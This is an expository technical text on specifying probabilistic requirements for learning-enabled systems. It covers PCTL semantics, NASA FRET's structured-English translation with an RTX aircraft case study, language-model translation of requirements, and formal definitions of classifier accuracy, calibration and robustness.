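An event with probability 1, which mathematicians say happens "almost surely", can still fail to happen. One path in the taxiing chain stays centred for ever. Its first n transitions have probability 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the whole path is possible but has probability zero. P≥1[F off] is therefore true in *centred*, while CTL's "on every path, eventually off" is false.

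The difference between holding almost surely (with probability 1) and holding on every path matters for requirements that something good eventually happens. A radio that keeps trying to send a message, with probability 0.9 of delivering it at each attempt, almost surely delivers it. There is still a path on which every attempt fails, so the radio would violate a requirement that the message be delivered on every path. Most engineers would rightly accept almost-sure delivery here.

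A prohibition holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds on every path. P≥1[G not off] means the same as "on every path, never off", because any path that leaves the runway does so after finitely many steps, and those steps have a positive probability. TaxiNet's requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway 100% of the time can therefore use either notation, and the invented aircraft fails it in both.

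### One probability inside another

Since P makes a state formula, engineers can put it inside another P. The sentence "whenever the aircraft is drifting, with probability at least 0.98 it recentres within two steps" has two plausible translations:

- **Per drift:** P≥1[G(drifting → P≥0.98[F≤2 centred])]
- **Per run:** P≥0.98[G(drifting → F≤2 centred)]

A checker evaluates the per-drift formula from the inside out. From *drifting*, the aircraft recentres within two steps with probability 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.981, so the inner formula is true in *drifting*. The "if … then" therefore holds in all three states, and the whole formula is true.

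The per-run formula requires that, with probability 0.98, every drift in the run end within two steps. In this chain the probability of such a run is zero, because almost every path eventually leaves the runway from a drifting state that the aircraft never corrects. The formula is also outside PCTL, because the F inside the G is not directly preceded by a P operator.

Here the position of P determines whether the bound applies to an encounter or a mission. Apart from an outer P≥1 like the one above, nested probability bounds are rare in published requirements. Mavridou and colleagues collected 332 requirements from an earlier survey and from papers citing it, and could not express four of them because of nested probabilities.

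### Choices that the model leaves open

A Markov chain requires a probability for each possible next state, but engineers often have no basis for assigning one. For example, they may not know how likely a pilot is to brake when the aircraft drifts. A Markov decision process can represent this choice without assigning it a probability, because it allows several actions in a state, each with its own transition probabilities. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995) studied how to check such models in *Model Checking of Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*.

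The drifting aircraft could have a second action, braking, after which it would recentre with probability 0.50, keep drifting with probability 0.498 and leave the runway with probability 0.002. A strategy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, based on the run so far. Fixing a strategy turns the model back into a Markov chain, with ordinary probabilities.

| Strategy when drifting | Leaves within 2 steps | Leaves within 3 steps |
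|---|---|---|
| never brake | 0.0005 | 0.00102 |
| always brake | 0.0001 | 0.000245 |

Kwiatkowska and Parker define P∼p[ψ] as true only if the bound holds for every strategy. The checker therefore finds the strategy that gives ψ the highest probability for an upper bound, and the lowest for a lower bound. The three-step requirement fails because the probability exceeds 0.001 if the pilot never brakes.

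If the choices depend on a pilot, the weather or anything else the engineers don't control, the requirement should hold under every strategy. If the engineers are programming the brakes themselves, they need only one strategy that works, and the model checker can return "always brake" as a design. When the engineers make some choices and the surroundings determine others, the suitable model is a two-player game in which the engineers' strategy has to succeed against every opposing strategy.

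When a probability bound must hold under every strategy, the bound and its opposite can both be false. In a Markov chain, exactly one of P≤0.001[ψ] and P>0.001[ψ] is true. In the braking model, both are false for three steps, because one strategy gives a probability of 0.00102 and another gives 0.000245. If "at most 0.001" is false, an engineer can conclude only that some strategy exceeds the limit.

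A more serious problem for learned components is that a strategy in this model chooses according to the aircraft's true state, while a real controller has only its detector's output. If the detector detects a drifting aircraft in 80% of steps, independently each time, and the controller brakes only then, the three-step probability is 0.000426 instead of 0.000245, which still passes. But the system may be unable to carry out a strategy that a checker finds by assuming perfect perception, so engineers should include the detector's errors in the model before they trust it.

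### What PCTL and PCTL* cannot express

P can only compare the probability of an event with a fixed number. Several kinds of requirement need something else.

*Expected values.* Requirements such as "achieve an average PARAMETER value of X" need an operator for averages, which PCTL lacks. An extension adds rewards, which are numbers attached to states or transitions, and an operator R that bounds their expected total. If each drifting step has a reward of 1, the formula R≤0.5[C≤10] bounds the expected number of drifting steps among the first ten. It holds in *centred*, where the expected number is about 0.47.

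An expected value can also be infinite. R≤r[F parked] bounds the expected reward that the aircraft collects before it parks, and Kwiatkowska and Parker set this reward to infinity on any path on which it never parks. In the model with parking, about 5% of runs end off the runway, so with a reward of 1 per step, the expected time to park is infinite and the formula is false for every r. The expected time until the aircraft is either parked or off the runway is 100 steps.

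*Long-run averages.* TaxiNet's "within the set distance 95% of the time" can refer to the share of time over a long run. Continuous stochastic logic, a relative of PCTL, has a steady-state operator S for this, as in S≥0.95[centred]. This share can differ from the probability of being centred at the next step. For example, the taxiing chain could be altered so that a drifting aircraft never leaves the runway and recentres with probability 0.91. A centred aircraft stays centred at the next step with probability 0.95, so P≥0.95[X centred] is true in the centred state. But over the long run the aircraft is centred only 0.91/0.96 of the time, or 94.8%, so S≥0.95[centred] is false.

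According to PRISM's *Property specification*, the model checker's property language includes PCTL*, continuous stochastic logic and reward-based properties. Mavridou and colleagues excluded requirements with rewards or steady states from their evaluation, so their counts don't measure how often engineers need such requirements.

*Conditional probabilities.* If the condition describes the present state, a nested P does the job, as in the per-drift formula. It doesn't help when the condition comes later than the event. Take "if the aircraft leaves the runway within three steps, then with probability at least 0.9 it had been drifting for two steps beforehand", which would give the pilot time to react. Its probability is a ratio:

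Pr(F≤3 off and F(drifting and X drifting)) / Pr(F≤3 off) = 0.000045 / 0.00102 ≈ 0.044

PCTL* can bound the numerator or the denominator of this fraction, but it cannot divide one by the other. Engineers can instead use the query form P=?[ψ], which returns the probability itself, and do the division outside the logic. Here they would find that the pilot hardly ever gets two steps of warning.

Some requirements compare two probabilities, such as "The new steering network is no more likely to leave the runway than the old one." Engineers cannot write either probability into the formula in advance, but they can query both and compare the answers. Many fairness requirements need other logics, which compare probabilities directly.

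PCTL and PCTL* also take the labels as given. Someone must decide how many metres from the centreline count as drifting, and the logic then treats 1 centimetre past that threshold the same as 3 metres past it. Signal temporal logic works with the distance itself.

### Uncertain probabilities and systems that keep learning

The taxiing chain contains exact probabilities, which tests of a real system never provide. Engineers may know only that p, the probability of leaving from *drifting*, lies between 0.005 and 0.015. If the probability of recentring changes so that the total stays at 1, the probability of leaving within three steps is 0.102p, which lies between 0.00051 and 0.00153. The bound of 0.001 holds for some of the possible chains and fails for others, so the engineers cannot tell whether the system meets the requirement.

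The formula shows that the requirement holds exactly when p is at most about 0.0098. This turns a requirement on the aircraft into a target for the steering, which engineers can test by itself.

Intervals that include zero cause problems for unbounded requirements. If p lies between 0 and 0.01, the probability of eventually leaving the runway is 0 when p is 0 and 1 for every other value. Narrowing the interval doesn't make the result more precise unless the new interval excludes zero.

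An interval can also mean either that a probability is fixed but unknown or that it can vary within the interval. Suppose a rover's detection rate is between 0.8 and 0.9, and it encounters two rocks. If the rate is fixed, the probability that the rover detects the first rock and misses the second is between 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the rate can change between rocks, the range widens to between 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The narrower range suits a network with fixed parameters as long as conditions stay the same, but the wider one is needed if the light changes or the software is updated.

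All of this requires a model with the right states. The research centre of the aerospace company RTX, which worked with Mavridou and colleagues, checked requirements against a PRISM model of an aircraft's taxi, take-off and landing system. In that system, conventional and learned sensors estimate the same quantity, detectors flag faults and inputs unlike the training data, and a selector merges the estimates. A Markov model can't contain every possible camera image, so it has to replace each network with a few probabilities, such as how often its estimate is wrong and how often a detector raises a flag when it should.

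Those probabilities depend on the surroundings, which must also be in the model. *Probabilistic relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (Ye, Woodcock and Foster, 2023) describes PRISM's Markov models as closed-world, meaning they take no outside inputs. If faded paint makes the network fail, the modeller must either add faded paint as a state, with a probability of encountering it, or accept a probability averaged over all taxiways.

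The chain's lack of memory is easier to fix. An aircraft that has drifted for two steps may be more likely to leave the runway than one that has just started drifting, perhaps because the network keeps misreading the same marking. The modeller can split *drifting* into two states, one for the first step and one for later steps. If an aircraft that is still drifting after one step leaves the runway with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, the probability of leaving the runway within three steps rises from 0.00102 to 0.001425.

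But splitting states makes the model larger, and model size is one of the main practical obstacles to model checking. Kwiatkowska and Parker report a communication protocol whose model has 1,048,575 states. An automatic method reduced this to 627 by merging states and calculating upper and lower bounds on the answer. When a model is too large even for that, engineers can estimate the probability from many simulated runs, which is called statistical model checking.

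A system that keeps learning after delivery is harder to model, because its transition probabilities change as it learns. In principle, the state could include the network's parameters, and the result would again be a Markov chain. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and no method of merging states is likely to make the model small enough to analyse.

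Conclusions about a fixed chain also don't carry over to a system that keeps learning. The taxiing aircraft would eventually leave the runway with probability 1 because its risk at each step, p, never fell. If learning halved p after every 1,000 steps, that probability would be about 0.65. Engineers could rely on this figure only if they knew that learning would keep halving p, which data from past taxiing can't confirm.

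It is probably more practical to treat each update as a new component and hold them all to the same interval. If every version of the steering keeps p below 0.0098, the three-step requirement holds whichever version is running, even if an update arrives during taxiing. The engineers then don't need a model of how the system learns, but they have to test every update against that limit before the aircraft uses it.

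## Translating structured English into probabilistic formulas

Most engineers would need help to write P≥1[G(drifting → P≥0.98[F≤2 centred])], and few of their customers could check it. One solution is to restrict the English so that each permitted sentence translates into exactly one formula. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) place such structured languages between ambiguous ordinary prose and formal specifications such as LTL.

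The earliest work on probabilistic requirements of this kind produced catalogues of patterns. Mavridou and colleagues describe several of these catalogues. Grunske's ProProST (2008) has eight patterns, each with a formula and a wording in structured English. In 2015, Autili, Grunske and colleagues combined patterns for ordinary, real-time and probabilistic requirements in one framework. Its PSPWizard tool lets engineers build a formula by choosing from a library. Another catalogue, QUARTET, covers robot missions and includes rewards, which PCTL lacks.

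An engineer using a catalogue has to find a pattern that fits. NASA's FRET instead builds the formula from the parts of a sentence that the engineer types in FRETISH, the tool's restricted English. FRETISH had no way to state a probability until Mavridou and colleagues added one in 2025.

### The seven fields

A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields. For example, a requirement on a system that detects aircraft or vehicles intruding on a runway could be written "in takeoff mode, whenever incursion, the detector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy detected", where a tick is one time step.

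| Field | In the example | If the engineer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| scope | in takeoff mode | the requirement covers the whole run |
| condition | whenever incursion | the rest applies once, from the start of the scope |
| component | the detector | not allowed |
| shall | shall | not allowed |
| probability | with probability > 0.9999 | the response must be certain (probability 1) |
| timing | within 10 ticks | "eventually" |
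| response | satisfy detected | not allowed |

The default timing is risky because if an engineer forgets the deadline, the formula uses "eventually", which even a very late detection satisfies. The component's name is compulsory but has no effect on the formula, which contains only labels such as "incursion" and "detected". If two detectors share a label, the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

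Mavridou and colleagues considered three positions for the probability. Placed just before the response, it would apply to "detected" in a single state. "Detected" is either true or false in that state, so its probability is 0 or 1, and a bound of 0.9999 would have the same effect as a bound of 0.5. Placed at the front, the probability would cover the whole "if … then" sentence, which could then be satisfied vacuously. They put it directly before the timing, where it applies to "detected within 10 ticks" but not to the condition. If a sentence has no scope or condition, this position and the front give the same result.

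FRET has a template for each combination of scope, condition, probability and timing. The original version had 160 templates, from eight scopes, two condition options and ten timings. Mavridou and colleagues count 560 in the extended version. The options they list give only 480 combinations (eight scopes, three condition options and ten timings, with or without a probability), and they don't explain the other 80.

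### Building the formula

Without its scope, the example is almost word for word a requirement from the RTX case study: whenever an incursion occurs, it must be detected within 10 ticks with probability above 0.9999. The algorithm builds the formula from the inside out.

| Step | Rule | Formula so far |
|---|---|---|
| timing | "within 10 ticks" becomes "eventually, in at most 10 steps" | F≤10 detected |
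| probability | put the result inside a P with the stated bound | P>0.9999[F≤10 detected] |
| condition | "whenever" becomes "always, if the condition holds, then …" | G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 detected]) |
| scope | no scope, so no change | G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 detected]) |
| outer operator | wrap everything in P≥1 | P≥1[G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 detected])] |

The temporal parts come from SALT, an existing specification language with a translator into LTL. LTL has no P operator, so the algorithm puts a placeholder where the probability belongs, has SALT translate the condition and scope around it, and then replaces the placeholder with the P formula. The last step turns the result into a state formula, which PRISM and similar model checkers can evaluate.

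FRET runs this algorithm once for each template and stores the results. When an engineer types a sentence, the tool looks up the template and fills in the names and numbers, which usually takes milliseconds. The same sentence therefore always produces the same formula.

A detector can satisfy the finished formula with a per-tick detection probability well below 0.9999, because it has ten ticks to notice an incursion. If it notices an undetected incursion with probability d at each tick, independently of earlier ticks, it succeeds within ten ticks with probability 1 − (1 − d)¹⁰. This exceeds 0.9999 if d is above about 0.602. A detector with d = 0.7 reaches 0.999994, provided that its misses really are independent.

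### "Upon", "whenever" and modes

FRETISH has two kinds of condition. "Whenever incursion" applies at every tick during an incursion, whereas "upon incursion" applies only at the tick when the incursion begins. The tool treats "when", "where" and "if" as synonyms of "upon", so "if there is an incursion" and "whenever there is an incursion" produce different formulas, although most readers would notice little difference between the phrases.

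Choosing "upon" or "whenever" can change whether a system meets the requirement. Suppose a detector detects 99,995 of every 100,000 incursions one tick after they begin and never detects the other five. When an incursion begins, the probability that it will be detected is 0.99995, so the detector meets the "upon" version. One tick into a missed incursion, the condition still holds but the probability of detection is zero. The detector therefore fails the "whenever" version, because the outer P≥1 allows no reachable state in which the inner bound fails.

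Both versions are valid. "Upon" limits how many incursions the detector misses, while "whenever" also requires it to be able to recover from a miss. A customer who asks for a 0.9999 detection rate probably means "upon".

Modes cause more trouble. One RTX requirement is that, in auto-takeoff mode, whenever an incursion occurs, the system detects it at the next time point with probability above 0.99. Its inner formula is

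P>0.99[(X detected) and not last]

where "last" is true if the aircraft leaves takeoff mode at the next tick. Mavridou and colleagues explain this as requiring detection at the next tick unless the current tick is the last one in the mode. But "unless" would need an "or", as in "(X detected) or last". With "and", an incursion in the final tick counts as a failure whatever the detector does. If takeoff mode has a one in 30 chance of ending at each tick, even a perfect detector satisfies the inner formula with probability only 0.967, so it fails the requirement.

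An engineer is unlikely to notice this by reading the full formula, which refers to the takeoff mode many times. NASA gives FRET users other ways to check a requirement, including an English explanation and an interactive simulator. The RTX engineers found both helpful. They also reported that using conditions and modes requires "a deeper grasp of the semantics" than a novice's intuition provides.

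### Proved form and tested meaning

Mavridou and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates and outputs a grammatical PCTL* formula. The proof goes through the algorithm's steps in order, covers every combination of timing and scope, and assumes that SALT terminates. It doesn't address whether the formula has the intended meaning. If the algorithm had translated "within 10 ticks" as G≤10, the formula would still be grammatical, even though it would require the label to stay true for all ten ticks.

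They test whether each generated formula matches the meaning of its template. Their software generates random Markov chains in which the mode, the condition and the response hold at random times. A separate program, called an oracle, uses the template to work out whether the requirement should be true in each chain. PRISM then evaluates the generated formula on the same chain. If the two results differ, there is a mistake somewhere. They used more than 7,000 chains, or about 12 per template if spread evenly.

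The tests showed that an early version of the algorithm used SALT's "optional" setting for the end of a scope when it should have used "weak". The formulas look similar, but under "optional" the requirement lapses if the mode never ends, so an aircraft that stayed in takeoff mode forever could have met the requirement without responding to any incursion.

The chains contain no loops except a final state that repeats forever. The oracle can therefore list every path, but the tests never include a system that switches between modes indefinitely or one that meets an endless series of incursions.

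A more serious problem is that the published oracle evaluates each satisfying path separately. It multiplies the transition probabilities between the trigger and the response on that path and compares the product with the bound. PCTL* requires comparing the bound with the total probability of all the satisfying paths, as PRISM does.

The earlier detector with d = 0.7 and the taxiing aircraft from the previous section show the difference. The aircraft's probability of leaving the runway within three steps must be at most 0.001.

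| | Detect within 10 ticks, above 0.9999 | Leave the runway within 3 steps, at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate paths | 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on | 0.0005, 0.000475, 0.000045 |
| Sum | 0.999994 | 0.00102 |
| PCTL* | requirement holds | requirement fails |
| Published oracle | every path fails the bound | every path meets the bound |

The oracle is therefore too strict with lower bounds and too lenient with upper bounds. It is guaranteed to match PCTL* only when a single path satisfies the requirement.

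So the published oracle and PCTL* do not agree. The program that ran the tests may differ from the published version. If it had checked paths one at a time, its results would have contradicted PRISM's on so many ordinary chains that its developers would surely have noticed. The most likely explanation is that the code adds up the paths' probabilities and the published pseudocode omits this step. However, the accompanying text also requires the probability of each sub-path to meet the bound. The source code of NASA's *FRET* is public under an Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone citing the 7,000 tests as evidence should first check how the oracle's code handles several satisfying paths.

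### How many published requirements fit

Mavridou and colleagues tried to express 391 requirements in the extended FRETISH and succeeded with 334, or 85%.

| Source | Collected | Expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Grunske's 2008 survey, mostly transport and defence | 133 | 108 |
| Papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark for probabilistic model checkers | 38 | 30 |
| RTX aircraft case study | 21 | 21 |
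| Total | 391 | 334 |

In 46 of the 57 failures, the requirement uses either an "until" with a deadline or a time interval that doesn't start at zero. FRETISH has "until" and "within 10 ticks", but it can't combine them in a sentence such as "keep the brakes on until the runway is clear, which must happen within 10 ticks".

The interval problem arises, for example, in the requirement that a queue should have a probability below 0.1 of becoming full between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. Subtracting the probability for "within 0.5" from the probability for "within 2" doesn't solve the problem. A queue that fills at 0.3, empties and fills again at 1 counts in both probabilities, so the subtraction removes it even though it became full during the interval.

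Another three fail because they nest temporal operators in ways that FRETISH doesn't allow, and four because they nest one probability bound inside another. The last four place a certainty inside a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the aircraft reaches a state from which it is certain never to leave the runway". Mavridou and colleagues attribute 44 of the 57 failures to time bounds and nested temporal operators, but the failures they list under those two causes add up to 49.

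The 85% is the share of PCTL* requirements that fit FRETISH. The share of all probabilistic requirements that fit must be lower, because the count leaves out requirements with rewards or steady states. Some of the 391 requirements were already formulas when Mavridou and colleagues collected them, so someone had already taken the difficult step from loose English to an exact meaning.

The test requirements were also not entirely independent of the language's design. Mavridou and colleagues added "whenever" because common patterns in the literature needed it, citing one from Grunske's catalogue as an example, and Grunske's survey then supplied the first set of test requirements. This is a sensible way to design a language, but 108 of 133 is probably a better result than a fresh sample would give.

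Five templates account for 233 of the 334 requirements, or 70%.

| Form | Requirements | Of these, from RTX |
|---|---|---|
| with probability p, within N | 84 | 0 |
| with probability p, eventually | 70 | 0 |
| upon C, with probability p, within N | 39 | 1 |
| with probability p, until S | 25 | 0 |
| whenever C, with probability p, within N | 15 | 2 |

Only three of the 21 RTX requirements fit these five forms, compared with 230 of the 313 from other sources. A third of the RTX requirements depend on a mode, compared with about 2% of the others. RTX's engineers were surprised that modes were so rare in the literature, since modes are common in control software. Published examples seem a poor guide to what an aircraft company needs, as the templates RTX used most have the fewest examples in the other three collections.

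### The RTX case study

The RTX requirements are also the only set that Mavridou and colleagues describe as concerning learned components. Most of them apply to the merged estimate that the selector produces from the aircraft's conventional and learned sensors, so they bound the probability that the combined system is correct but do not specify how well each neural network must perform.

FRET translated each sentence almost instantly, but agreeing on what the sentences should mean took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. This was nearly an hour and a half per requirement, even though the partner already knew formal logic. The RTX engineers still thought the tool would make PCTL* accessible to ordinary engineers and greatly speed up the work of experts.

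Even after those discussions, some of the published translations need care. One sentence requires the detector to detect a runway incursion "before an unsafe separation distance is reached". FRET translates its timing with the "release" operator, R:

detected R (not unsafe)

The formula requires the distance to be safe at every tick up to and including the one when detection occurs, or at every tick if detection never occurs. A run without detection can therefore satisfy the formula. If the intruding vehicle turns back by itself in 99,995 of every 100,000 incursions, the formula is true with probability 0.99995 even with the detector switched off, which meets a bound of 0.9999.

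This reading suits an engineer who cares only about avoiding the unsafe distance. To make detection compulsory, the engineer can add a requirement with a deadline, such as the 10-tick one. But if each requirement has a bound of 0.9999, together they guarantee only that both conditions hold with probability above 0.9998. FRET doesn't calculate this combined bound. It lets users arrange requirements as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of robot-assisted dressing, notes that this arrangement doesn't create any logical relationship between them.

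The same sentence contains a numerical slip. The English version requires a probability "greater than 0.99%", but the FRETISH version has 0.9999. 0.99% is 0.0099, which would allow the detector to miss 99% of incursions. The writer probably meant 99.99%, the figure in a similar requirement in the same table. If the writer meant 0.99, the detector could miss 100 times as many incursions as the formula allows. FRET accepts any of the three numbers because each is a valid probability, so only a person who compares the two versions can catch the slip.

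The 10-tick requirement has a smaller mismatch. The English original specifies detection "before 10 time units", but F≤10 also accepts detection at the tenth tick. With only nine ticks, the detector's probability of noticing the incursion at each tick would have to exceed 0.641 instead of 0.602. A separate requirement also has to limit false alarms, because if "detected" only means that the alarm is on, a detector whose alarm is stuck on meets this one.

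Another sentence requires the merged estimate to be "accurate" under ideal conditions, and the translation requires it to equal the true value exactly. A real distance sensor never achieves this. A finite Markov chain can only represent distance in steps, so the result depends on the step size the modeller chooses. An estimate that is 40 centimetres out may count as exact with one-metre steps, but not with ten-centimetre steps.

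### Language models as translators

Language models can attempt to translate unrestricted English, which FRET can't read. Most of the recent work translates into LTL. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tests models on 15 requirements that its researchers had already formalised by hand for comparison. They favoured small, cheap models because engineers would query them repeatedly and some organisations can't send their requirements to an outside company. They also had the models explain each formula in English, to help the evaluators when a formula's intent was unclear.

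A test of this size can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes but can't measure well how often it makes them. If a model translated 12 of 15 typical requirements correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 52% to 96%. The explanations also need caution because a language model might explain the requirement correctly after writing a formula that means something else, whereas FRET derives its explanation from the same template as the formula.

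Other projects add constraints or extra steps to the language model's translation. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses the logic's grammar to restrict the output, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines compact language models with symbolic reasoning. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) breaks a requirement's meaning into a hierarchy before translating it. A grammar can guarantee that the formula is well formed, the property Mavridou and colleagues prove for FRET, but not that it means what the engineer intended.

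Good results on LTL wouldn't show that a model can place a probability correctly. For the 10-tick requirement, a model might plausibly produce this instead of FRET's formula:

P>0.9999[G(incursion → F≤10 detected)]

The formula bounds the probability that the detector catches every incursion in a run, although it is grammatical and contains the right labels and numbers. The detector with d = 0.7 catches each incursion with probability 0.999994, so it meets FRET's version of the requirement. Over a run with 100 incursions, its probability of catching them all is 0.9994, so it fails the formula's bound.

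Mavridou and colleagues suggest using FRETISH as an intermediate step, so that the language model writes a FRETISH sentence and FRET produces the formula. They report that this made translations significantly more accurate in one of their projects, but give no figures. They also cite *InterTrans* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2025), in which intermediate steps made translations of computer code 18 to 43% more likely to be correct. This gives some reason to expect that intermediate steps help, but *InterTrans* didn't test requirements, temporal logic or FRETISH.

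The better reason to write requirements in structured English first is that it makes mistakes easier to see. An engineer who can't read PCTL* can still notice that a sentence has "upon" where it should have "whenever", or that a deadline is missing. FRET then translates the sentence into a formula the same way every time, which a language model may not do.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, likewise want foundation models to draft specifications but not approve them. They list checks that a generated specification should pass: correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability (at least one possible system could meet it), traceability to the original requirement, and agreement with the system's observed behaviour.

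Most of these checks would miss the "0.99%" error. The number 0.0099 has the right syntax and type, and a system can easily satisfy the bound. Observing the detector wouldn't reveal the error either, because a detector that works well meets both 0.0099 and 0.9999. The remaining check is traceability, which requires someone who knows the requirement's purpose to compare the formula with the original sentence.

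## Stating the accuracy and robustness of a learned component

A FRETISH requirement on a runway detector takes the label "detected" as given. That label often comes from a classifier, a component that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of answers. Temporal logic is of little use in a requirement on the classifier alone. With fixed parameters, a typical classifier gives the same answer for the same photograph regardless of earlier inputs, so there is no sequence of states for "always" or "until" to describe. An engineer could still write P≥0.95[X correct], but someone would have to define "correct" and find the probability by other means.

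Requirements on classifiers therefore use inputs, labels and a distribution instead of states and paths. Let x be an input, y its true label, f(x) the classifier's output and 𝒟 a distribution over pairs (x, y). A requirement bounds the probability of an event that involves x, y and f(x).

### Accuracy, precision, recall and calibration

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 images from a car's camera, and 100 of them show a pedestrian. The detector reports a pedestrian in 150 images, and 90 of those do show one.

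| Measure | Definition | Value on these images |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | P(f(x) = y) | 930/1,000 = 0.93 |
| precision | P(y = pedestrian given f(x) = pedestrian) | 90/150 = 0.60 |
| recall | P(f(x) = pedestrian given y = pedestrian) | 90/100 = 0.90 |

If the detector has low recall, the car can hit pedestrians it fails to detect, while low precision makes it brake unnecessarily. Like the earlier detector that never reports a rock, one that always outputs "clear" has high accuracy (0.90 here) but a recall of 0. Its precision is undefined because it never reports a pedestrian.

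Many classifiers also output a score s(x) between 0 and 1 that engineers would like to treat as a probability. The classifier is calibrated if

P(y = pedestrian given s(x) = p) = p

for every score p that it gives. Of the images with a score of 0.7, 70% then show a pedestrian. Exact equality is too strict for a real component, so a practical requirement groups scores into bands and allows a tolerance. Calibration doesn't make a detector useful, though. One that gives every image a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 images, since a tenth of them show a pedestrian.

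### Local robustness

An accurate classifier can still change its answer when an image changes imperceptibly. In a well-known example by Goodfellow and colleagues, noise too faint to see made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Local robustness excludes this around a given input x. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x), for every possible input x′

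where d is a distance and ε is the largest change allowed. A common choice for d is the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, then x′ may differ from x in every pixel, but by no more than 0.05 in each.

This definition compares the classifier's outputs only with each other, so the detector that always outputs "clear" is robust at every input. Engineers can exclude this detector by replacing f(x) on the right-hand side with the true label y, which requires the classifier to be correct at x as well as consistent around it.

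The pixel distance between two images is also a poor guide to whether they differ in meaning. Shifting a photograph two pixels to the left can turn black pixels white, putting the image far outside the permitted ε even though the scene is the same. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, therefore gives a version of robustness, called semantic robustness, that starts from descriptions of scenes. A renderer R turns a description s into an image R(s). If s and s′ are similar, for example differing only slightly in a car's position or colour, the classifier must give similar outputs for R(s) and R(s′). The guarantee then depends on how closely the renderer's images resemble the camera's, which is another domain assumption that needs justifying.

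### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can be locally robust at every possible input. An image that the classifier calls "pedestrian" can be faded into one that it calls "clear" in 20 equal steps. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so no pixel changes by more than 0.05 in a step. The answer must change at some step, so the classifier isn't robust for ε = 0.05 at the images on either side of that step. The same argument works for a smaller ε, with more steps. Better training can't help, and a person who had to answer "pedestrian" or "clear" for every image would also have to switch answers at some step.

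The argument works only if the half-faded images count as inputs. A robust classifier can exist if the requirement covers only images that the camera could take, and any two of those images with different labels are more than 0.05 apart. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use the term "data manifold" for the inputs that a network receives in practice, and say that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it.

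A probabilistic version requires robustness at most inputs instead of all:

P(f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where (x, y) follows 𝒟

This permits a decision boundary as long as few inputs lie near it. Suppose a classifier tells day from night by whether an image's average brightness exceeds 0.5, and is always right. With ε = 0.05, the classifier is not robust when the average lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. If averages are uniform between 0 and 1, about 10% of images fall in that band, but if every image has an average below 0.4 or above 0.6, none do.

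The band can also contain almost all images. If each of an image's 784 pixels had an independent random brightness, the average would nearly always be between 0.46 and 0.54, and the classifier would be robust at only a few images in a million. The example shows how tiny changes to many pixels add up, although photographs aren't random noise.

The probabilistic version permits exceptions, which an attacker can look for. With δ = 0.01, the requirement covers 99% of the images drawn from 𝒟. An attacker who can choose the scene, for example by deciding where to put a sticker on a road sign, will choose one from the remaining 1%. The requirement also depends on 𝒟, whereas plain local robustness at a single input does not.

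If x′ is random, most small perturbations of x must keep the label, which is an even weaker requirement. It suits sensor noise but gives almost no weight to a rare image constructed by an attacker.

Cordeiro and colleagues mention another repair, confidence-based robustness, which allows the classifier's answer to change only for inputs close to the decision boundary. This repair needs no distribution. But if engineers identify those inputs by the classifier's low confidence, a classifier that is never confident satisfies the requirement vacuously.

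### Datasets as possible worlds

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) expresses accuracy, precision, recall and robustness in one logic, an extension of statistical epistemic logic. In the standard semantics of epistemic logic, someone knows a statement if it is true in every "possible world" that they cannot rule out. Kawamoto's possible worlds are datasets in which each row holds an input, its true label and the classifier's answer.

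Here h means "a person sees a pedestrian in x" and ψ means "the classifier reports a pedestrian in x". Each is true or false of a single row, and the operators turn them into statements φ about a whole dataset.

| Formula | When it is true of a dataset |
|---|---|
| P_I ψ | the share of rows in which ψ is true lies in the interval I |
| h ⊃ φ | h is true in some rows, and φ is true of the dataset made up of those rows |
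| Δ_T φ | φ is true after a transformation T, such as data cleaning |
| K φ | φ is true of every dataset within distance ε of this one |

The distance in the last row is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. It is the largest change to any input when the two datasets' inputs are matched to make that largest change as small as possible. K therefore covers every way of perturbing each image by at most ε.

A recall of at least 0.9 is h ⊃ P[0.9,1] ψ. With K in front, it becomes Kawamoto's robustness property:

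K(h ⊃ P[0.9,1] ψ)

This means that however anyone perturbs the images, by at most ε each, the classifier reports a pedestrian in at least 90% of those in which a person still sees one. Kawamoto's own pedestrian example uses the single number 0.9 instead of the interval. Taken literally, that requires a recall of exactly 0.9 in every perturbed dataset, so a detector with higher recall would fail the requirement.

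In this notation, robustness is recall that holds under perturbation. K can also precede precision, which gives a requirement that perturbed images not cause too many false alarms. This requirement matters to the driver behind an autonomous car. Kawamoto knew of no earlier formalisation of such properties.

The logic also treats random variation differently from deliberate attacks. It assigns probabilities to the rows within a dataset but not to the perturbed datasets, because nobody knows how likely an attacker is to choose each one. K requires the property to hold for every perturbed dataset, much as a bound in a Markov decision process has to hold for every strategy.

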